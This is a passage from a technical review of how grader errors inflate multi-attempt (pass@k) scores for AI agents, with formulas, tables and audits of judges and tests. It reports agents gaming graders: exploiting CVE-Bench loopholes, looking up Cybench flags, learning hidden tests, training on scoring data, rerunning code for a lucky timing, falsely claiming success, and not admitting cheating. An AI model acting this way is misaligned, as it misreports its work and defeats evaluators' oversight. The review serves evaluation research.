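The HealthBench result is less certain. Its 175 re-scored runs contained 537 submissions, about three per run, so ten runs produce about 31 marks. If the judge's errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 31 marks for equally good answers would be too high by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.37 for the highest of ten. Noise could therefore explain more of the gain than an estimate based on ten marks suggests, although clustered errors would again reduce the effect.

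### When the agent looks for the grader's mistakes

An agent that keeps failing a test program can search for something the program wrongly accepts, and once it finds it, the agent can pass at will. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, calls this grader gaming. They distinguish it from solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

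With grader gaming, f rises during the search. If f₁ is the false-positive rate for the first submission, f₂ for the second and so on, the floor becomes

1 − (1−f₁)(1−f₂)…(1−f_k)

Suppose f starts at 0.1% and doubles after every rejection. The floor after ten submissions is then 72%. A tester who measured f only on first submissions and assumed it stayed at 0.1% would put the floor at 1%.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured false positives directly. They changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written tasks and told agents to follow the tasks as written, so every pass was a false positive. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, but 2.9% of a set based on short, single-file problems.

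Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate from 33% to 38% on impossible SWE-bench tasks and from 80% to 83% on the original tasks. If each submission to an impossible task had an independent 33% chance of a false pass, ten submissions would have raised the pass rate to 98%. Most of the false passes therefore occurred on the first submission, probably because the agents could read the tests and didn't need a rejection to learn what would pass.

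When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, false passes fell almost to zero, though agents also did worse on the original tasks. On the more contradictory set, GPT-5's false passes fell from 54% to 9% when it could report that a task was faulty and stop. So requiring agents to keep submitting can itself produce false passes.

Newer models still do this, and notes from earlier work can make it more common. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reran these impossible tasks with agents that carried notes from earlier interactions. Among runs that finished, the notes raised the rate of false passes from 60% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 22% to 34% for Claude Fable 5. Runs are not independent if the agent remembers what happened in the others.

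### What CAISI found in its own records

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched its past test records for runs that had passed by cheating. Several language models read each record alongside the intended solution and rated their confidence that the agent had cheated. People then checked every successful case. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures are lower bounds because the tool could miss cases.

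| Benchmark | How the agents passed | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |

CVE-Bench asks an agent to use a particular software vulnerability to cause a specified effect on a server. The grader checked only for the effect, so it also passed some runs in which agents caused it in another way. These false positives made up 4.8% of all runs, so f, the share of unsuccessful runs that the grader passed, must be higher.

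The false passes were concentrated on certain tasks. CAISI found that several models had discovered the same loopholes, including on at least three of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks. If 4.8% of runs passed falsely on every task, ten runs per task would produce at least one false pass on 39% of tasks. If all the false passes fell evenly on three tasks, the figure would be 19%, and more runs could not raise it above 20%. Fixing those three tasks would then eliminate the false passes until a new model found another loophole.

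Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Agents often tried to guess Cybench flags from clues in the task, but this never worked. The false passes on Cybench came from correct flags that agents found online. So an exact-match grader can have essentially no random errors and still accept runs that don't demonstrate the skill being tested.

Some of these agents broke no stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench instructions hadn't forbidden looking up flags and its CVE-Bench instructions hadn't required agents to use the specified vulnerability. *CheatBench* (2026) changed one sentence in the instructions for a chess task, and cheating fell sharply. The false-positive rate f therefore depends on the instructions as well as on the grader, the agent and the task.

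### Excluding the runs that cheated

The way testers score runs that exploit the grader can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an independent testing organisation, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In some cases, the model had used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Counting cheating runs as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

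If an agent makes ten runs at a task, of which two really succeed, four game the grader and four fail, pass@2 is 87% when the gamed runs count as successes, 38% when they count as failures and 60% when the tester discards them. Discarding them assumes that they would otherwise have gone like the rest, which is generous if the agent mostly games tasks it can't do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since an agent that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it.

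Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in tests of AI research skills, the model exploited the grader in two ways that the company hadn't seen before in these tests. In one, it moved work outside the part of a program that the test timed. In the other, it trained a forecasting model on the data the grader used for scoring. Anthropic excluded the trials it had flagged, and people checked every trial that achieved the maximum score. Checking the top scores is sensible when the best result counts, because a successful exploit is likely to be among them.

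The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on human review. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, though this rate counts attempts rather than false passes. AISI manually reviews records for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. Asking the models could not replace this review because they didn't reliably admit what they had done.

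An agent can also inflate its score without breaking into anything. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes another case, in which the model was optimising a program's speed for a user. At the end, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, in search of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The record was about two standard deviations below the median, which chance could easily produce in that many runs.

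## Measured error rates of agent graders and the inflation observed

Published false-positive rates for agent graders range from 0.2% to well over half. If errors are independent, an agent that makes ten attempts at each impossible task would get a false pass on 2% of the tasks at the lowest rate and on nearly all of them at the highest. Much of the variation in published rates comes from which failed attempts the researchers used and how they decided that those attempts had failed.

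### Judges of web and computer tasks

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built *AgentRewardBench* from 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks, with experts labelling each attempt. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary, no language-model judge exceeded 70% precision, so each judge's false discovery rate, the share of accepted attempts that were failures, was at least 30%. If the agents succeeded on 30% of attempts and a judge recognised 80% of those successes, 70% precision would correspond to an f of about 15%. Li found an f of 12% to 26% on the same attempts, which is consistent with this estimate.

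Rosset and colleagues measured f directly on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their staff labelled the first set, of 140 attempts, and contractors labelled the second, of 106. Two existing judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, accepted between 22% and 60% of the failures. The researchers' own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria for each task and picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It accepted 1% of the failures in the first set and 8% in the second.

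The 1% figure is uncertain because it rests on few failures. The published accuracy figures imply that the set contained only about 60, of which the judge wrongly passed roughly one. One mistake in 60 is compatible with an f as high as 9%, which would raise the ten-attempt floor from 10% to about 61%.

A newer model improved the older judges, but partly by making them stricter. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in the WebVoyager judge, f fell from 45% to 10% on the first set, but the share of successes the judge missed rose from 24% to 44%.

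Human labels are also uncertain. After the contractors read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. They may have missed those failures the first time, or the reasoning may have persuaded them to change correct verdicts. If they missed real failures, the original labels made the judges' false-positive rates look lower than they were.

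Rosset and colleagues then used the Universal Verifier as the reference for a larger comparison. WebVoyager's own judge passed Fara-7B on 74.6% of tasks, while the Universal Verifier passed it on 37.9%. On all three benchmarks, the benchmark's own judge accepted a larger share of GPT-5's runs than of Fara-7B's among those the Universal Verifier marked as failures. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the judge accepted 49% of these runs for GPT-5 and 23% for Fara-7B.

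Errors in the reference, the Universal Verifier, could explain much of this pattern, which resembles the leniency towards stronger agents that Li found. The Universal Verifier missed 31% of the successes in the contractors' set. If its error rates were the same for both agents on Online-Mind2Web, about 40% of the GPT-5 attempts it rejected would be real successes, compared with 5% of Fara-7B's. A judge that correctly accepted those successes would be scored as making false positives.

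### Judges that can inspect the result

Most of these judges only read a record of the attempt. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gave judges tools to inspect the files, databases or documents that an agent had left behind, and tested two models as judges on 516 attempts at 155 tasks. Tools cut GPT-5 mini's f on spreadsheet tasks from 37% to 9%. Tools helped less on database tasks, where DeepSeek-V3.2's f fell from 70% to 57%. On one kind of search task, its f rose from 21% to 36%.

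The judges usually found the evidence but misjudged it. In file-handling tasks, 56% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading what a tool returned and 37% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. One task required the agent to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but the agent left one copy of each behind. The judge considered the correct interpretation but accepted the agent's as "defensible".

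Shi and colleagues chose agent attempts to balance successes and failures, and left out very difficult tasks. The precision measured on such a set doesn't apply to an ordinary benchmark, and the false-positive rate applies only if the chosen failures resemble the ones an agent normally produces.

### When the agent says it succeeded

An agent's own report can mislead a judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 1,730 failed attempts from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Advani uses the term "false successes" for failures in which the agent claimed success in its last message. These made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

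Advani gave five language models a set of 295 attempts and asked them to tell false successes from real ones. The set also contained failures that the agent had admitted. The final state of the database determined which attempts had succeeded. The study reports AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed. It scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification.

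AUROC summarises performance across every possible pass mark, so it doesn't determine f at any one of them. However, Advani also reports that when the best judge rejected the fifth of attempts it scored lowest, it caught 25% of the false successes, so its f for this kind of failure was 75%. Its f for all failures would be lower, because judges were much better at recognising failures that the agent had admitted. The five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

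Another of the study's comparisons is weaker. When each flagged 10% of attempts, a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and nearly half of the judge's, where even a perfect judge could catch only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of attempts. The classifier's AUROC of about 0.83 is better evidence that it was more accurate.

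The study also reports an AUROC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. That test compared false successes with admitted failures. A perfect judge would reject both groups and score about 0.5, so the result is weak evidence of how often judges accept failures.

### Prepared errors and real ones

Researchers often test a grader on failures they created on purpose, because they then know the right verdict. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, and then had experts grade real attempts. Their judge, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, checks a workbook against more than a hundred criteria, such as whether formulas contain typed-in numbers.

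They report a "false positive rate" of 0.31% on prepared examples, but they count a violation of a criterion as a positive, so this is the share of good work that the judge wrongly flagged. The equivalent of f is the share of violations the judge missed, which was 3.4% on prepared examples (11 of 327 verdicts) and 11.1% on 12 real workbooks (about 25 of 220 violations, working back from the published figures).

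Prepared errors were probably easier to catch than real ones because a task's author made each by adding one clear violation of one criterion to a correct workbook. In a real attempt, a label can be only somewhat clear, or an assumption only partly documented. Real errors are also the ones that remain after the agent has checked its own work, and a judge that is a similar model may overlook the same things.

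The simplest way to prepare a known failure is to leave the task undone. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in web applications, ran two browser-based graders on 200 applications that still contained the original bug. The graders wrongly passed 0.2% and 0.8% of the applications. A partial fix that removes the bug from one page but leaves it on another would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues also used failures that were probably easy to spot when they checked image evaluators by pairing images with the wrong prompts.

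Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniStepBench* that their main judge had credited even some runs with empty output or missing files. A second judge reviewed suspicious cases and removed 143 positive scores from 9,218 runs, or 1.6%. This is a share of all runs, not of failures, and it excludes any false passes that didn't trigger the review.

The spreadsheet figures also apply to single criteria, so a workbook's chance of passing depends on how many violations it has. Poeltl and colleagues allow one violation among the most important criteria. Suppose a workbook has two such violations and is otherwise perfect. If the judge misses each with an independent probability of 11.1%, and never flags good work, it wrongly passes the workbook 21% of the time. With four such violations, it wrongly passes the workbook only 0.5% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one false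 pass is 91% with two violations and 5% with four. An agent that nearly succeeds every time can therefore receive far more false passes than one that fails badly.

### Tests for code

Unit tests also produce false positives, and audits of them report several different quantities. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original ones. This is a false discovery rate, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The false positive rate f, the share of wrong patches that are accepted, can be much higher. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, so it failed 37.8% of tasks under the new tests. The original tests had accepted its patches on 16.6% of all tasks despite those failures, which makes f about 44% for that agent.

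Datacurve compared the tests in its newer coding benchmark, DeepSWE, with those in SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, it took 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times per task, and asked a language model whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

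It isn't entirely clear whether 8.5% is f. VentureBeat's wording suggests that it is the share of wrong patches that passed. Noqta, a technology site, writes that roughly a third of SWE-Bench Pro trials received the wrong grade, which is right only if both percentages are shares of all trials. In that case, f would be about 17% if half the patches were wrong. Noqta gives the number of runs as 789 for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE.

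DeepSWE's 0.3% amounts to only one or two patches, and Datacurve had an interest in the result. Still, DeepSWE's design should make its tests more reliable. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 113 original tasks, each with a hand-written grader that checks what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it.

Using a language model as the reference adds another source of error. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), models judged whether patches that had passed their tests were correct. Two people then checked 15 patches that the models had judged wrong. One agreed with the models on 10 and the other on 12. If Datacurve's model overcounted to the same degree, the 8.5% would fall to between 5.7% and 6.8%.

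OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro task by task and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. Most of the problems the audit describes cause correct work to fail. For example, some tests demand details the task never mentioned. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, while software engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

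These are shares of tasks, so they limit how far false passes can accumulate. Suppose the tests wrongly accept 8.5% of failures on average, as in Datacurve's audit. If the errors are spread evenly across all tasks, the floor after ten attempts is 59%. If they all fall on the 9.4% of tasks with weak tests, the floor is about 9%, however many attempts the agent makes. The true floor could be higher, because OpenAI reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and other tasks may also have weak tests.

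### The rates compared

The table's last column gives the false-pass floor for ten attempts, assuming independent errors. It is blank where the study's figure isn't a false-positive rate for whole attempts. Cells with two values list them in the same order as the samples or graders.

| Source | Task and grader | Source of truth | Sample | Result | Floor at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Web tasks, WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | Human annotators | 140 and 106 attempts | f = 45% and 60% | over 99% for both |
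| Rosset and colleagues | Web tasks, WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | Human annotators | same | f = 10% and 28% | 65% and 96% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Web tasks, WebJudge with o4-mini | Human annotators | same | f = 22% and 40% | 92% and 99% |
| Rosset and colleagues | Web tasks, Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | Human annotators | same | f = 1% and 8% | 10% and 57% |
| Lù and colleagues | Web tasks, language-model judges | Experts | 1,302 attempts | precision at most 70% | |
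| Shi and colleagues | Spreadsheet edits, GPT-5 mini with tools | Scripts and human review | 38 attempts | f = 8.8% | 60% |
| Shi and colleagues | Database tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | Scripts and human review | 100 attempts | f = 56.6% | over 99% |
| Advani | Customer service, best of five judges | Final database state | 295 attempts | AUROC = 0.64 | |
| Poeltl and colleagues | New spreadsheets, GPT-5.6 Sol | Prepared errors | 327 verdicts | 3.4% of violations missed | |
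| Poeltl and colleagues | New spreadsheets, GPT-5.6 Sol | Experts | 12 workbooks | 11.1% of violations missed | |
| *SWEeper-Bench* | Unrepaired web applications, two browser-based graders | Known bugs | 200 applications, three runs | f = 0.2% and 0.8% | 2% and 8% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, original tests | Stronger tests | Passing patches from 30 agents | false discovery rate = 19.8% | |
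| Datacurve, in VentureBeat | SWE-Bench Pro, its tests | Language model | 789 attempts | f = 8.5%, if a share of failures | 59% |
| Datacurve, in VentureBeat | DeepSWE, its tests | Language model | 735 attempts | f = 0.3%, if a share of failures | 3% |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro, its tests | Engineers and AI agents | 731 tasks | weak tests in 4.1% to 9.4% of tasks | |

The floors are useful for comparing graders but don't predict benchmark results, because real errors tend to cluster. The samples are also small for this purpose. Shi and colleagues' 8.8% comes from 38 attempts, about half of which failed, so it rests on only one or two accepted failures per run.

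The table's lowest values come from failures that the researchers prepared or from tests written for a benchmark. Judges that compare a short answer with a known one can do even better. The UK AI Security Institute measured 0.05% for this kind of judging on exam questions. An f below 1% would be unusually good for judges that have to decide from a long record whether an agent did what a user wanted.

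### Multi-attempt scores that researchers rechecked

In 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues reported an early check for false positives in mathematics in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Google's Minerva models. They scored only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning could pass. With 256 attempts per problem, pass@256 was about 41 points higher than the score from taking the model's most common answer. They examined a sample of the answers that only pass@256 had credited and found that about 30% were false positives. Removing that share cuts the gain to about 29 points.

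Even a small f can add 12 points over 256 attempts. False passes would add that much if the model could never solve 30% of the problems and each attempt at those problems had an independent 0.2% chance of reaching the right answer by faulty reasoning. Most of the gain still remained after the check.

The closest equivalent for agents is in *Beyond Task Completion*, which removed corrupt successes from results covering four attempts per task on τ-bench. GPT-5 judged compliance with six requirements, including following the shop's or airline's policy, reporting data accurately and answering every direct question.

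| Agent and domain | One attempt, before and after | Pass@4, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% → 58% | 92% → 87% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% → 27% | 83% → 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% → 16% | 84% → 36% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% → 44% | 74% → 68% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% → 30% | 62% → 52% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% → 9% | 62% → 22% |

In retail, rescoring lowered GPT-5's pass@1 by 21 points but its pass@4 by only 5, because its four attempts at a task usually included a clean success. Mistral's pass@1 fell by 52 points and its pass@4 by 48. Its clean successes were rare and clustered on a few tasks. If each attempt at every task had had an independent 16% chance of a clean success, Mistral's rescored pass@4 would have been 50%, not 36%.

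These drops don't measure the original grader's false-positive rate, because the new requirements change what counts as success. An agent that processes the right refund but misstates the refund policy passes under τ-bench's original definition but fails under the new one. Some of the removed successes were failures under any sensible definition. In a few cases, the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action, and the attempt passed by accident. Many others were less clear. In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, and much of the rest concerned what the agent told the customer.

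The judge was fairly reliable when it reported a violation. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes it removed and agreed with 94% to 95% of the decisions for each agent. That review couldn't measure how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents, so if it overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, its pass@4 fell by less than it should have.

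### What the studies don't measure

None of these studies compares judged pass@k with true pass@k for the same agent as k grows. That comparison requires many attempts at each task, each with a judge's verdict and an independent label. With 20 attempts per task, researchers could calculate both scores for every k up to 20 and see how far the real inflation falls below the independent-error prediction.

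*Beyond Task Completion* kept the number of attempts at four and changed the definition of success. The Minerva check used a large k but did not involve agents, and the researchers examined only a sample of answers. Shi and colleagues selected up to three successes and three failures for each file or database task, so the share of successes in their sample doesn't show how often an agent succeeds.

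Datacurve came closest, with three runs per task for each of ten model configurations, and both the tests' verdict and a separate judgment for each run. That is enough data to compare judged and true pass@k for k up to 3, and to check whether false passes recur on the same tasks. But the figures reported from the audit are averages over all the runs, which aren't enough to do either.

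## Detecting and correcting inflated scores

Labelling every attempt by hand would remove the inflation but make the grader unnecessary. Other methods use far fewer labels, but each leaves some errors in place.

### Rechecking the accepted attempts

False positives occur only among attempts that the grader accepted, so a tester can find them by rechecking only those attempts. In the earlier example, the agent completes half the benchmark's tasks on 20% of attempts and can never complete the others, and the grader recognises 80% of successes and accepts 1% of failures. If the agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the grader accepts about 89 of the 1,000 attempts. To calculate pass@10, the tester can move on to the next task after confirming one success, which reduces the work to about 50 rechecks.

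| Attempts per task | Judged pass@k | After an accurate recheck | True pass@k | Rechecks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.8% | 41.3% | 44.6% | about 50 |
| 100 | 81.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | about 100 |

The recheck can't restore successes that the grader missed, so at ten attempts the score goes from slightly too high to too low. At a hundred attempts, the grader has almost certainly accepted at least one success on every task the agent can do, so the rechecked score is right.

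If k is smaller than the number of attempts made, the tester has to recheck every accepted attempt and put the number of confirmed successes into the usual pass@k formula. For the ten attempts at a customer return, this removes attempts 3 and 9 and leaves only attempt 6. The estimate of pass@5 falls from 91.7% to 50%, below the true 77.8%, because the grader had wrongly rejected attempt 5.

Rechecking should start with tasks that have only one or two passes. If the false positive rate f is 1% and errors are independent, the grader passes three or more of ten attempts at an impossible task only about once in 9,000 tasks. But an agent that has found a loophole can pass every time, so at least one pass on every task is worth rechecking.

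Two recent benchmarks show how many errors this kind of recheck can leave uncorrected. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people read every attempt that the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, had accepted, and found no false positives. Two annotators then read the rejected attempts and found 37 and 35 successes that the scripts had missed, including 34 that both identified. In one, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", which wasn't on the script's list of allowed names. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, the experts who contributed the tasks studied the agents' output files, which showed that 9 of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures.

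The recheck can also be wrong. If it accepts 20% of the false positives it sees, f falls from 1% to 0.2%, which still leaves a floor of 18% at a hundred attempts. People may do worse on difficult cases. *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous attempts. Each agreed with the reference on 49% to 60% of them. Written guidelines raised this to 56% to 67%, mostly by making them less likely to accept plausible failures. These attempts were unusually hard to judge, but the false positives that reach a recheck have already fooled one grader. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the annotators accepted the agent's choice, overlooking that the screenshot was from a phone.

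*Grading the Grader* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that reading a short extract was more reliable for confirming that an answer was wrong than that it was right. It recommends reading the full record of any suspected false positive. Because that is slow, CAISI uses language models to select records for people to read. It deliberately had the models flag too many records at first, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a case the models miss. The models were much more reliable when given the intended solution. CAISI also had to tell them whether the attempt had passed, because they had difficulty determining this from the record.

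### Requiring two accepted attempts

The stricter version of pass@k that Wang and colleagues used for image generators, which credits a task only after two accepted attempts, needs no labels at all. Suppose the grader accepted c of n attempts. A group of k attempts fails the new test if it contains no accepted attempt or exactly one. There are C(n−c, k) groups of the first kind. For the second, there are c ways to choose the accepted attempt and C(n−c, k−1) ways to choose the others. The estimate is therefore

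1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) − c × C(n−c, k−1)/C(n, k)

For the customer return, with three accepted attempts out of ten and k = 5, this gives 1 − 21/252 − 105/252, or 50%.

If each attempt passes independently with probability s, the expected value is 1 − (1−s)^k − ks(1−s)^(k−1). On an impossible task s equals f, so the floor becomes

1 − (1−f)^k − kf(1−f)^(k−1)

When kf is small, the new floor is about (kf)²/2. With f = 1% and ten attempts, the floor falls from 9.6% to 0.4%. The table shows the effect of errors clustering on some of the impossible tasks.

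| False-positive rate f | At least one pass in ten | At least two passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 5% on every task | 40.1% | 8.6% |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 32.6% | 13.2% |
| 50% on a tenth of tasks, 0 on the rest | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 100% on a twentieth of tasks, 0 on the rest | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The last four graders all accept 5% of failures on average. Requiring a second pass removes most of the inflation when a grader's errors are scattered, but none when the grader accepts every failure on certain tasks. A second pass also does little against an agent that exploits the same loophole each time.

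Requiring at least two successes instead of one almost removes rare successes from the score. An agent that completes a task on 2% of attempts succeeds at least once in ten attempts 18.3% of the time, but at least twice only 1.6% of the time. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts does so at least once 99.9% of the time and at least twice 98.9% of the time. To have an even chance of credit on a task it completes on 1% of attempts, an agent needs 69 attempts if one success is enough and 168 if two are required. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can ever complete a task would do better to recheck the passes on tasks the agent passed only once.

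The two-pass score is most useful for testing whether a comparison depends on isolated false passes. Wang and colleagues compared slow image generators with their faster imitations. The fast versions usually led with one image per prompt, but the slow ones overtook them as the number of images grew. The researchers recalculated nine comparisons using the two-pass score, one of which concerned a generator setting rather than a pair of models. In eight, the order at 256 images stayed the same and the crossover took twice as many images. Requiring two passes would cause roughly that delay even with a perfect grader. In the ninth, which had been almost a tie, the slow model's 0.4-point lead became a 0.9-point lead for the fast one.

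Two false positives can satisfy the two-pass score, so Wang and colleagues overstate its protection when they call it "FP-immune". At their estimate of f for one evaluator, the two-pass floor for 256 images is 0.3%, but at the upper limit of that estimate it is 5.6%.

They also tried stricter pass marks, reasoning that false positives tend to score just above the threshold. A moderate increase moved the crossovers earlier. The strictest mark delayed two of them almost to the end of the 256 images, so the order of the models was more reliable than the point where it changed.

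### Measuring the false-positive rate on known failures

A tester can find f by running the grader on attempts that are certain to be wrong. Wang and colleagues' mismatched images are such attempts. They needed no hand labelling because the researchers paired each prompt's checks with images made for four other prompts.

False positives were too rare to explain the slow models' leads in the main comparisons. At the observed rate of one false pass in 3,200, a set of 256 incorrect images has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one false pass, with an upper bound of 31.6%. Using the upper bounds, false positives could have added at most 0.5 to 3.9 points to the slow models' scores, while those models led by 6.3 to 15.6 points. The closest case was the model Sana, which led by 6.3 points with a possible inflation of 3.9.

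As the researchers acknowledge, mismatched pairs don't test near misses, such as a picture of a red car for the prompt "a pink car". For agents, the equivalent would be grading an attempt at one task with another task's tests, and almost any grader would reject such an attempt. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, tested its graders on empty attempts and near misses. The graders rejected every empty attempt, and the paper describes the near misses as the informative part of the test.

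In the same paper, a person also labelled 120 real attempts, chosen to include many on which the two graders disagreed. The person passed 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and 19 of the 24 that only the other grader had passed. Oversampling disagreements is an efficient way to find errors, but the sample has to be reweighted before it can be used to estimate f.

Testers need to run the grader on these failures even when the right answer seems obvious. An early version of *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of fact-checking judges, reported that judges with access to a reference text accepted no false claims in one test. That figure came from a simulation that assigned the judges the correct labels. When actually run, the judges accepted 42 of 300 corrupted claims. These claims contained added statements that the reference text didn't mention, and the judges checked only whether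 a claim conflicted with the text.

### How many known failures are enough?

Suppose the grader accepts none of N independent known failures. The 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so (1−f)^N = 0.05. For large N, this gives about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Since the floor is 1 − (1−f)^k, its upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(k/N)

In *Grading the Grader*, the grader accepted none of 81 known failures, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate, f, at 3.6%. At that rate, if errors are independent, the grader would still have a 31% chance of accepting at least one of ten failed attempts.

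To keep the floor below 5%, N must be at least k × ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or 58.4 times k.

| Attempts k | f must be below | Failures needed with no false pass | Failures needed with one false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 | about 930 |
| 100 | 0.051% | about 5,840 | about 9,250 |

If the agent can submit several answers per attempt, k is the total number of submissions.

A good grader can easily fail this test. A grader with an f of 0.1%, one fifth of the limit for ten attempts, has a 44% chance of accepting at least one of 585 failures. Testers should therefore plan to use more than the minimum of 585. The failures must also come from many tasks, because 585 failed attempts at 20 tasks contain much less information than the formula assumes.

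Running a judge on 585 prepared failures costs little. But if people have to confirm each realistic near miss, certifying the judge for a hundred attempts could take more work than rechecking every accepted attempt.

### Correcting the rate for one attempt

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Solving the earlier formula s = tp + f(1−p) for p gives

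p = (s−f)/(t−f)

The formula requires t to be larger than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out.

In the earlier example of a thousand attempts, the grader accepted 13.5%, with t = 90% and f = 5%. The corrected success rate is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, which is the true rate. If all the tasks are equally hard, the correction lowers pass@10 from 76.5% to 65.1%.

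That calculation treats t and f as known. In practice, a tester estimates them from m₁ known successes and m₀ known failures, and the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[s(1−s)/n + (1−p)² f(1−f)/m₀ + p² t(1−t)/m₁] / (t−f)²

With 1,000 graded attempts, 100 known successes and 100 known failures, the 95% interval is 4.8% to 15.2% for the success rate and 39% to 81% for pass@10. Three-quarters of the variance in the estimated success rate comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate f, so Lee and colleagues recommend labeling more failures than successes when the pass rate is low. Their rule would divide the 200 cases into about 164 failures and 36 successes, reducing the success rate's margin of error from 5.2 to 4.5 percentage points.

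The correction becomes much less useful when successes are rare. If the true rate in this example were 1% instead of 10%, the margin would still be about 5 points. The true pass@10 would be 9.6%, but the estimate could be anything from zero to 48%. Labelling 200 of the agent's attempts directly and ignoring the judge would give a margin of about 1.4 points.

Lee and colleagues compared the two uses of labels on Chatbot Arena and found that none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct labelling. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge beat direct labelling. Li found that, when comparing two versions of an agent, using a judge alongside 80 labelled tasks made the interval only 5% narrower than using the labels alone.

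### What happens near zero

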